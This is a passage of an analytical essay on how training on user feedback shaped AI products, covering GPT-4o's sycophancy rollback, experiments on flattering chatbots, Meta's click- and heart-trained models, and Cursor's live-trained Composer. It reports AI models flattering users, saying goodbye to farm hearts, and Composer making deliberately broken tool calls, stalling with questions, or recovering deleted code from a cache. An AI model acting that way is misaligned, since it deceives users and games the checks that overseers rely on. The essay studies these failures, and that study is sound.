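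OpenAI's account is milder. The company acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but maintains that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The difference affects how much blame the people who approved the release deserve. In OpenAI's account, they had good figures and a vague unease, whereas the employees say colleagues had already identified a fault that the company's own rules prohibited. OpenAI admits that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it among its release checks. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022, according to the Times.

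OpenAI considered holding the update back because of testers' impressions alone, but launched it because of positive signals from users. It later said this was "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT's most vocal users began complaining immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

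OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, and described its replies as "more balanced". But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. They report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people using one with a milder form of the same problem.

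The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The article does not show that the chatbot caused every crisis. But some of the people worst affected that spring and summer came back every day, for many hours a day, which counts as success when the measure is the return rate. Averages also hide small groups. After a later model came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 people would include about seven of them, too few to affect the average.

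### Whether the same figures would mislead other developers

If people generally prefer flattery, any developer who ranks models by user ratings risks repeating OpenAI's mistake. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports experiments that tested whether people have this preference.

They first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The study used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, according to a preprint of the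 same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Sycophancy therefore existed before OpenAI added the thumbs signal in April 2025, and it also existed in other companies' models.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested how people respond to sycophancy. In two of them, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done, assigned at random.

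Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality, and those who had chatted with the sycophantic model trusted it more. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that participants were about as likely to mention the sycophantic chatbot's objectivity as the other chatbot's, so users could not be relied on to notice the bias.

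A developer choosing between these two chatbots by users' ratings or stated intentions to return would pick the sycophantic one, whatever the developer's own values. But the comparison was unusually stark, because the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked the harshness more than they liked the flattery, and a tactful but honest chatbot might have scored much closer to the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

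The experiments also measured people's stated intentions after a single session, not whether they came back. OpenAI's trial tracked real use, but HH differed from the other versions in several ways, so something other than sycophancy might explain its higher return rate. Together, the two sources make it likely that sycophancy raises both ratings and return visits, at least in the short run, but the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain.

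This does not explain why so many people complained about HH once everyone had it. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Flattery may also become more irritating with repetition, or in tasks where people want criticism, such as editing a manuscript. OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Pressure on OpenAI after the rollback

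In May 2025, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned a trial phase for some updates, with volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback. These changes gave staff stronger grounds for rejecting a popular version.

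In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, but that it still looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. According to the employees, HH had done well on that kind of measure.

The same post announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Safety researchers had suggested these months earlier, after OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this could be partly because unhappy people use chatbots more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team for reminders. According to three employees, some colleagues thought the study was too small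 and not rigorous enough, and the suggestion was set aside until reports of serious harm appeared.

On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This countered the effect of the thumbs data, which had also worked through the reward. In the invented example above, where thumbs count for 40% of the reward and the flattering reply leads by 0.04, deducting 0.05 for flattery would put the candid reply ahead again.

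On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. A model can improve more on a score it was trained on than in general use, so OpenAI's early measurements in real conversations are more informative. In those conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These are the company's own preliminary figures, but such a large reduction suggests developers have considerable control over the trait.

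OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, and many users objected. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) found that losing the old model was the biggest complaint on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The following week it restored GPT-4o to the standard menu for all paying subscribers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. He also announced that a warmer personality for GPT-5 was coming.

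An OpenAI update on 3 October reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80%, according to the company's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). But the same month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this account to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack.

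The 5% target was a goal for staff. It was not in the chatbot's instructions, and the Times report does not indicate that it became a reward in training. Staff could have pursued it with faster replies or new features that had no effect on sycophancy. The target was also finite, although a company that meets one growth target usually sets another.

A later memo had a much more direct connection to training. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. He asked for "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues explain that this meant relying more on sources such as one-click feedback, the approach that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. That approach had also increased daily use, which one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". According to the Journal,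 Altman now believed that the company had mitigated the worst effects.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its notice of 29 January, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some paying users wanted more time to move their creative work and preferred its warmth. Their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a choice of tones and controls for warmth. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes free users, it understates the model's popularity among the paying subscribers who could select it. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and developers could still use it in their own products (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

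Making a chatbot warmer need not make it more sycophantic. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like. The tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply endorsed their behaviour did. Making a chatbot warmer without making it more sycophantic may still be hard in practice. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.1 Instant, the version for quick replies, did slightly worse on mental health and emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5, though better than the August version. The results do not establish that warmth was the reason.

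### The market, or a decision to trust a metric

Some commentators blamed commercial incentives. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) cited the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who accused OpenAI of "optimizing for engagement". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly argued that OpenAI had put immediate gratification ahead of the risk of harm. Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt a product and keep using it. They call for regulation.

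The evidence for market pressure is stronger for the months after the rollback than for the release. Neither OpenAI nor the Times describes a competitor or a financial emergency that forced the company to launch HH in April. Keeping GG for a few more weeks, or releasing another version from the shortlist, would probably have done the company little harm. By October, managers were explicitly citing competition as a reason to increase use, and in December Altman connected it to the data that shape the reward.

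OpenAI's staff also had real choices. They decided to add the thumbs signal, to release HH despite the testers' doubts, and later to penalize sycophancy in GPT-5. This was not direct selection, because HH did not spread by earning money or copying itself. But the rollback is only limited evidence that OpenAI acted independently of the market, since public complaints are a form of market pressure too. GPT-5 is better evidence, because OpenAI made it less sycophantic even though its experience with GPT-4o suggested that flattery increased use. But the company also had other reasons to act, including the reports of harm, and by November 2025 it faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

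The most convincing interpretation is that competition influenced what OpenAI measured and how urgently it wanted those numbers to rise, while people at the company decided how much weight to give them. OpenAI's later decisions partly support Critch's claim. It never brought HH back, but it restored GPT-4o within a day when paying customers protested, and it returned to user signals within eight months of blaming them for a failure. Measuring sycophancy in the models it trained after December 2025 the same way as in GPT-5 would show whether returning to user signals undid the earlier improvement.

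## Models trained on clicks, reactions and conversation length

Chai Research and Meta have described training on users' behaviour in more detail than OpenAI did for GPT-4o, including the signals, formulas and results of live trials. They based rewards on ordinary business data: whether people kept chatting, which advertisements they clicked on, and which replies they marked with a heart. None of these systems is an agent in the full sense, because each writes a reply or an advertisement and then waits for a person. But developers can train agents with the same methods.

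### Chai's filter on replies

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted to make the replies more engaging without paying people to rank them, so they labelled replies using users' behaviour. They labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it, and as satisfactory unless the user pressed the button for a new reply. A third label used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. The team trained reward models to predict these labels.

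Chai's chatbot was GPT-J, a language model that the team had fine-tuned on novels. It wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a filter showed users the one with the highest predicted score, a method called *best-of-N sampling*. Chai did not use reinforcement learning at this stage. The filter left the chatbot itself unchanged, so switching it off would have restored the old behaviour at once. Even with the filter, if GPT-J would write a particular reply once in 10,000 attempts, users would see it at most about four times in 10,000, however well it scored.

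According to the paper's summary, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention, the share of users who come back, rose by more than 30%. The 70% figure appears only there. The largest increase in the reported experiments is about 54%, and part of it came from replacing Chai's chatbot with one that others had fine-tuned differently.

The summary also implies that the longer conversations brought people back. A 30-day trial of three reward models suggests the connection is weaker than that. The model that predicted whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention on day 30 by 12.1%. The model that predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. The model that predicted both outcomes raised length by 16.8% and retention by 30.3%. The margins of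 error on retention are about 4.5 points each, so the difference between 12% and 25% is probably real, but the difference between 25% and 30% may be due to chance.

A company that ranked these three reward models by conversation length would have picked the one that improved retention the least. A company might well rank them that way, because length is much easier to measure. Irvine and colleagues could measure it after twelve hours, whereas measuring retention took thirty days and required the same users to stay on the same chatbot throughout.

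Chai's staff wrote the rule for choosing among the four replies, and the app applied it automatically to every message. Choosing among sixteen would have made conversations another 13.6% longer, but it would also have quadrupled the computing cost and slowed replies, and a delay of just one second shortened conversations by 3%. Chai kept to four for these reasons, not because it had decided that conversations were long enough.

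### Clicks as a reward for writing advertisements

Meta's advertising tools for Facebook include a language model that rewrites an advertiser's text in several ways, and the advertiser chooses which versions to run. Meta trained the first models to imitate curated examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, trained on how often people had clicked on past advertisements.

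Many advertisers had already tested several human-written texts for one advertisement while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same. Meta's team paired these texts and marked the one with the higher *click-through rate*, the share of views that led to a click, as the better of the two. This gave about 7 million pairs. A reward model learned to give each text a score *r*, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that text A gets the higher click-through rate:

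P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two texts have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% probability of winning, and a lead of one point raises that to 73%. During training, an algorithm adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns high probabilities to the texts that won.

The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of unseen pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors probably come from the data, since click-through rate also depends on who Facebook's delivery system showed the text to. Reinforcement learning can benefit from this slight advantage by applying it to many texts, but it also exploits the reward model's mistakes.

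Advertisers usually want purchases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, and say they used clicks because purchases were too sparse. Each of their texts had at least 2,000 views, and 2,000 views at a click-through rate of 3.1% produce about 62 clicks. If one clicker in fifty buys something, that is about one purchase, and chance alone could easily make it none or three. *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a different part of an advertising system, where training directly on purchases and similar outcomes was unstable because there were so few of them. The reward can therefore move away from what the advertiser is paying for because the proxy is easier to count.

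From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or the best imitation model. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.0296). The reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval for the increase of under 1% to about 13%.

Advertisers also ran more versions of their texts (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), but they did not create more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but their main measure was clicks. If the additional people who clicked were less likely to buy, the advertisers gained less than 6.7%, and possibly nothing.

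### The penalty for drifting from the reference model

AdLlama's training did not maximize the click score alone. For a request *x* and a text *y* written by the model π, the algorithm maximized the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref) − α · length(y)

The first term is the reward model's score. The middle term uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL, which measures how far the trained model has moved from a reference model, π_ref, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. To calculate the divergence, one divides the trained model's probability for a text by the reference model's, takes the logarithm, and averages the result over the texts the trained model writes. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the trained model often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. The last term deducts α for every token,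 because the model otherwise tended to write longer and longer texts.

To see what β does, suppose the model can write only two texts of equal length, a plain one with a reward of 0 and a piece of clickbait with a reward of 1, and the reference model writes the clickbait 10% of the time. Without the KL penalty, the best strategy is to write clickbait every time. With the penalty, the best strategy multiplies each text's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. The share of clickbait is then 23% if β is 1, 45% if β is 0.5, and more than 99.9% if β is 0.1.

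The KL penalty therefore limits optimization, and the developer decides how tightly. It deducts more from the reward for additional clicks the further the model's behaviour has to change to get them, but it does not set a number of clicks that counts as enough. It also penalizes a harmless change as much as a harmful one, and does not protect against bad behaviour that the reference model already has.

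The limit covers only one round of training. If a developer retrains the model every month on the same reward, with last month's model as the new reference, each round in the example with β at 1 multiplies the odds of clickbait by about 2.7. After five rounds the share is 94%, the same as after one round with β at 0.2. Several small updates can therefore move a model as far as one large update, unless the developer keeps the original model as the reference. Chai's filter had a similar limit. Best-of-four sampling can make no reply more than four times as likely, which keeps the divergence below the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. That limit did not shift over time because the chatbot stayed the same.

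Jiang and colleagues found that, despite the penalties, AdLlama's texts became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain number of training steps, even though the reward score rose reliably. To choose which saved copy of the model to use, they checked the copies against a second reward model trained on different data and asked people to compare some of the texts. Human judgement of the writing therefore helped determine how far AdLlama was optimised for clicks.

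### Hearts for a chatbot's replies

The third system was a version of Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. Users could press and hold on a reply to leave a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and connected with long-term satisfaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* compared several signals from users' first day with whether those users were still active in the second week. When the proportion of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%, and more thumbs-down went with lower odds. The analysis controlled for the number of first-day prompts and other factors. However, people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so the correlation does not show that earning more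 hearts would keep more users.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They combined it with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, which were based on trained annotators' judgements. All versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 (about 9% of the total) in the "moderate" one and 0.3 (about 23%) in the "aggressive" one. The training also used best-of-four sampling and a KL penalty.

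| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | none | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The heart rates come from a live trial in which each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness scores and safety violations come from fixed sets of test prompts, and the safety prompts were adversarial. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but both measures got worse. Helpfulness fell much further in the aggressive version. Safety worsened by about the same amount in both versions, so even a small weight on hearts reduced safety.

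The 28% increase is small in absolute terms. A million replies from the baseline version received about 1,000 hearts, and a million from the aggressive version received about 1,280, or roughly one additional heart for every 3,600 replies. The gain is very unlikely to be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 187 to 374 additional hearts per million. The moderate version's gain of 97 hearts per million is less certain, with an interval from 7 to 187.

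Such a small change can hardly affect retention, even if the correlation with hearts is causal. If the retention analysis measured hearts per reply, an increase of 0.028 percentage points would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. Meta's researchers chose this proxy for its connection with retention, but it could rise by more than a quarter with almost no change in retention.

### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

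The most obvious case of reward hacking in this experiment was the chatbot's habit of ending conversations. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in every turn, mostly when the user's messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The chatbot picked up this habit because users often left a heart as a friendly way to finish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart.

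Saying goodbye was an inefficient way to get hearts. The aggressive version wrote about 21,000 more replies with "bye" per million than the baseline. If each of these had a 0.2% chance of a heart instead of 0.1%, they would account for only about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A reward hack can therefore become common in a model's replies while adding little to the score.

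This result also weakens the assumption that a model trained on commercial data will try to hold people's attention. Thumbs ratings were part of the reward for the ChatGPT update that testers found too eager to keep talking, but training on hearts, a very similar signal, produced a chatbot that ended conversations early. The trial of the heart-trained versions measured hearts, so it did not show whether people chatted less or came back less often. But this reward would have been a poor choice for a company that wanted long conversations.

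### What developers chose and what users supplied

Meta's researchers made all the formal decisions. They picked hearts over thumbs, set the weights, and judged that the moderate version was better balanced. Commercial interest influenced their choice of signal, because they favoured one that correlated with retention. They did not train on retention itself, which they say can be much harder to model.

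But neither Meta's staff nor its users deliberately chose to reward warm farewells. Han and colleagues write that their reward signal "is defined by users, not by researchers", which makes it harder to interpret. A person who leaves a heart on a goodbye is being polite, not asking for more goodbyes. The signal also came from an unusual sample, since only one reply in a thousand received a heart and these replies were often about emotional or personal matters. The habits of the people who left hearts then shaped how the chatbot spoke to everyone.

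Some user feedback conflicted with the company's aims. People rarely leave a heart on a chatbot's refusal, so the reward model trained on hearts sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. The researchers tried to filter these cases out of the data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The heart model was also poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones. A developer that trained on hearts alone would have had nothing to counteract either fault.

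Even the aggressive version is not clearly a maximizing agent. Its training optimized a score for one reply at a time, so it did not reward the model for steering a user over several turns towards leaving a heart reaction. The model acquired a cheerful manner and a habit of saying goodbye. Rewarding a model for a whole conversation, or for a user's return the next day, would be more likely to teach it to plan ahead.

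### Training for engagement as companies described it in 2026

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, March 2026) is Meta's most detailed account of training for engagement. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement "breadth", the average share of days on which people used the characters, and "depth", the average amount of use among people who used them.

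Eight versions went through week-long trials with the public between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. With the twelfth version, breadth stayed almost the same and depth fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model had rated its replies above its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts taken from real users, an unusually high figure. The model had learned to raise its reward score more than user engagement. Nie and colleagues then decided that a new version should win no more than 65% of such comparisons, and ideally about 60%.

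This ceiling limits each round of training, but the aim is unbounded because no level of engagement counted as final. The team adopted the ceiling because smaller steps on the predicted score led to larger gains in actual engagement. Each successful version became the starting point for the next. The reference model for the KL penalty moved too, since it was a running average of the initial model and later ones.

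Nie and colleagues also tried rewards based on users' reactions but decided not to use them directly in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, and the researchers compare this with ChatGPT's sycophancy. Users also seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so a model trained on thumbs-ups would learn to give a long answer when it should first ask what the user meant. The team relied mainly on annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were, and used predictions of users' behaviour only to help select training examples. This reduced the influence of business data on the reward, but A/B tests of engagement remained the main measure of success for each new version.

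Some habits did not come from the reward. In one experiment, the team removed emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Developers who look only at the reward would miss this kind of habit.

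Advertising companies have moved the reward closer to sales. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the Chinese company Baidu that writes advertisements and is rewarded according to the predicted chance that a viewer will click and then buy or take another action the advertiser wants. The predictor is trained on both clicks and these later actions, so the plentiful click data helps it estimate the rarer actions. The model is also rewarded for ads that are accurate, relevant and not misleading, and penalized for overused phrases, since readers tire of them. In live use, the rate of views that led to a purchase or other desired action rose by 9.19% compared with the previous system.

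Wang and colleagues first define the task as maximizing this rate while meeting minimum standards of quality and variety, but for training they replaced the minimums with a single combined score. With a combined score, a large enough gain in predicted sales might outweigh the deduction for a misleading text, whereas a fixed minimum would exclude any text that fell below it, whatever its predicted sales. Developers can prevent this with a large enough deduction, but they have to choose its size correctly.

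*AdNanny* (2026) describes a language model for advertising tasks that is rewarded according to how much its output helps other advertising models. This is measured partly by the increase in clicks that those models predict, so users' behaviour affects the reward only through predictions based on what they did in the past.

A developer can also improve business figures without rewarding them. *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about advertising. Its rewards included faithfulness to source documents, working links, style and safety. In a live comparison with an earlier system, the share of answers that users liked rose from 0.21% to 0.27%, dislikes fell from 0.26% to 0.18%, and conversations became 17.5% longer. Conversations may have grown longer because people found the assistant more useful or because they needed more questions to get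 an answer. But the increase in likes suggests that a system can succeed commercially without being trained on commercial measures, at least where people want correct answers and can recognize them.

A companion chatbot's replies often can't be checked against a correct answer, and Meta's results give developers a reason to collect data on users' behaviour more often. When Nie and colleagues trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version instead of older versions, engagement depth was 10.6% higher and breadth 1.6% higher. Older data show how people responded to a chatbot that has since been replaced, so a company that trains on engagement benefits from shortening the time between a conversation and the next update. At least one developer of a coding agent has cut that time to a few hours.

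## A coding agent retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor is a code editor in which AI models write and change software for programmers. One of these models, Composer, is an agent that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished a task. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor trained Composer on its users' reactions. The company released a new version as often as every five hours, whereas Meta updated the model behind its AI characters about once a month. Five-hourly releases allow more than thirty versions a week, too many for staff to study closely, so Composer's behaviour depends heavily on how they have written the reward and the tests.

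### How Cursor taught a model when to stay silent

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract people, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing.

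They explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore gains 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model gets the most reward by staying silent whenever the chance is below 25%. Cursor's staff can move this threshold by changing the reward values. If a rejected suggestion carried no penalty, the model would do best to suggest something every time.

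Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more. But users still determine which suggestions succeed, while the developer sets the penalty for those that fail.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions for the same amount of typing therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was fewer rejections, which would have fallen by about 30% if users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions. A company that counted only accepted suggestions would have seen almost no improvement.

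### From a user's reaction to a new version

Composer learned to code in simulated projects before Cursor trained it on real users. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, explains that people won't use a bad agent, so it would get no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies Cursor with computing infrastructure, adds that developers can run the same task 16 or 128 times in a simulation and compare the results, but they get only one attempt with a real user. But simulations imitate computers much better than they imitate people, and Cursor uses live training to close that gap.

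Each round of live training starts with a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model. Cursor serves it to users of Auto, a setting in which the company chooses the model for them. The editor records how they respond, usually within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, and its software converts signs that users were pleased or displeased into rewards. Reinforcement learning on these rewards produces a new checkpoint. Cursor tests it, including on coding tasks taken from its own engineers' work, and releases it unless it has become significantly worse. Each round takes about five hours.

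Cursor has a technical reason to work this fast. Reinforcement learning is most reliable with *on-policy* data, meaning data produced by the same model that is being trained. Training on data from earlier versions makes the model more likely to take a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor therefore has to release each update before it can collect good data for the next one. For Tab, releasing an update and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours.

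Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Its measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, users who used to send 100 dissatisfied messages would now send about 97. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the length of the trial or the margins of error. The first two measures are also probably close to what the training rewarded. The results therefore show that the method changes how users respond, but are weaker evidence that the code improved.

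### Two ways Composer escaped negative reward

Composer acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to another program to do things like read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success earns 1 and a failure −1, an honest attempt at a task that Composer completes 30% of the time earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call brings no penalty because the example is discarded.

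The model did not need to form a plan to make the broken calls, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Each penalized failure made honest attempts at similar tasks less likely. The probabilities of all the model's possible outputs add up to one, so the alternatives, including broken calls, became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and scoring them as failures. It does not explain how its staff discovered the problem.

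In the second failure, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. This failure was harder to recognize because programmers want an agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions Composer had already asked. Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that the share of responses containing edits was falling. It would have collapsed if they had not changed the reward to stabilize it.

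In both failures, as with Tab's silence, the model could avoid a likely penalty by not making a real attempt. Cursor had chosen the point at which giving up became worthwhile for Tab, but for Composer that point was an accident of how Cursor had processed the data and written the reward.

Frequent releases can also hide a gradual change. If the edit rate fell by 1% with each checkpoint, every checkpoint might pass a test that compared it only with the previous one. After 34 checkpoints, or about a week, the rate would be 29% lower. Comparing new checkpoints with a fixed older version would reveal the change. So would a chart of the edit rate over time, which Cursor had.

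### What users can and cannot expose

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit a flaw anywhere from data collection to the reward calculation. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it earns a higher score, because real users want their work done and will object. Each attempted hack then helps reveal a flaw in the training system, much as a bug report would.

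Composer's successor, Composer 2.5, supports the first half of this argument. Cursor trained it partly on simulated tasks in which it had to rebuild a feature deleted from a working program. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another case it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct a third-party API, the interface through which a program uses another developer's code. Tests determined the reward for these tasks, and such workarounds could pass them just as ordinary programming could. Cursor caught the workarounds with AI monitoring tools, so a developer can also detect cheating without users.

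Cursor's failures give less support to the second half. Users presumably noticed when Composer broke a tool call, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so the users' annoyance could not affect training. Staff discovered the excess of clarifying questions through monitoring, not from a wave of complaints. A developer can detect a reward hack from user reactions only if it records those reactions and counts them correctly.

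Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it leads to a better model by definition. That condition is hard to meet. A programmer notices immediately when a program crashes, but may not find a security flaw for months, long after the reaction that Composer learned from. People also keep mediocre code when fixing it is more trouble than living with it, and the measure of edits that stay in the code counts these edits the same as ones that satisfied the user.

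Some harm falls on people who aren't users. A programmer may like a tool that collects strangers' personal data, and a reward based on that programmer's reaction would count this as a success. Users can also fail to notice harm to themselves, as when people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred chatbots that wrongly took their side. Problems are easier to catch in coding agents than in companion chatbots because developers can check much of the agents' work with automatic tests. Cursor's argument is therefore convincing for faults that quickly get in a programmer's way, but slow or hidden harm and harm to others need separate tests.

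### An incentive to change the users

A model can also get better reactions by changing the people who react. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem in systems that recommend news. If a developer scores such a system on how accurately it predicts clicks, the system can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away those with varied tastes.

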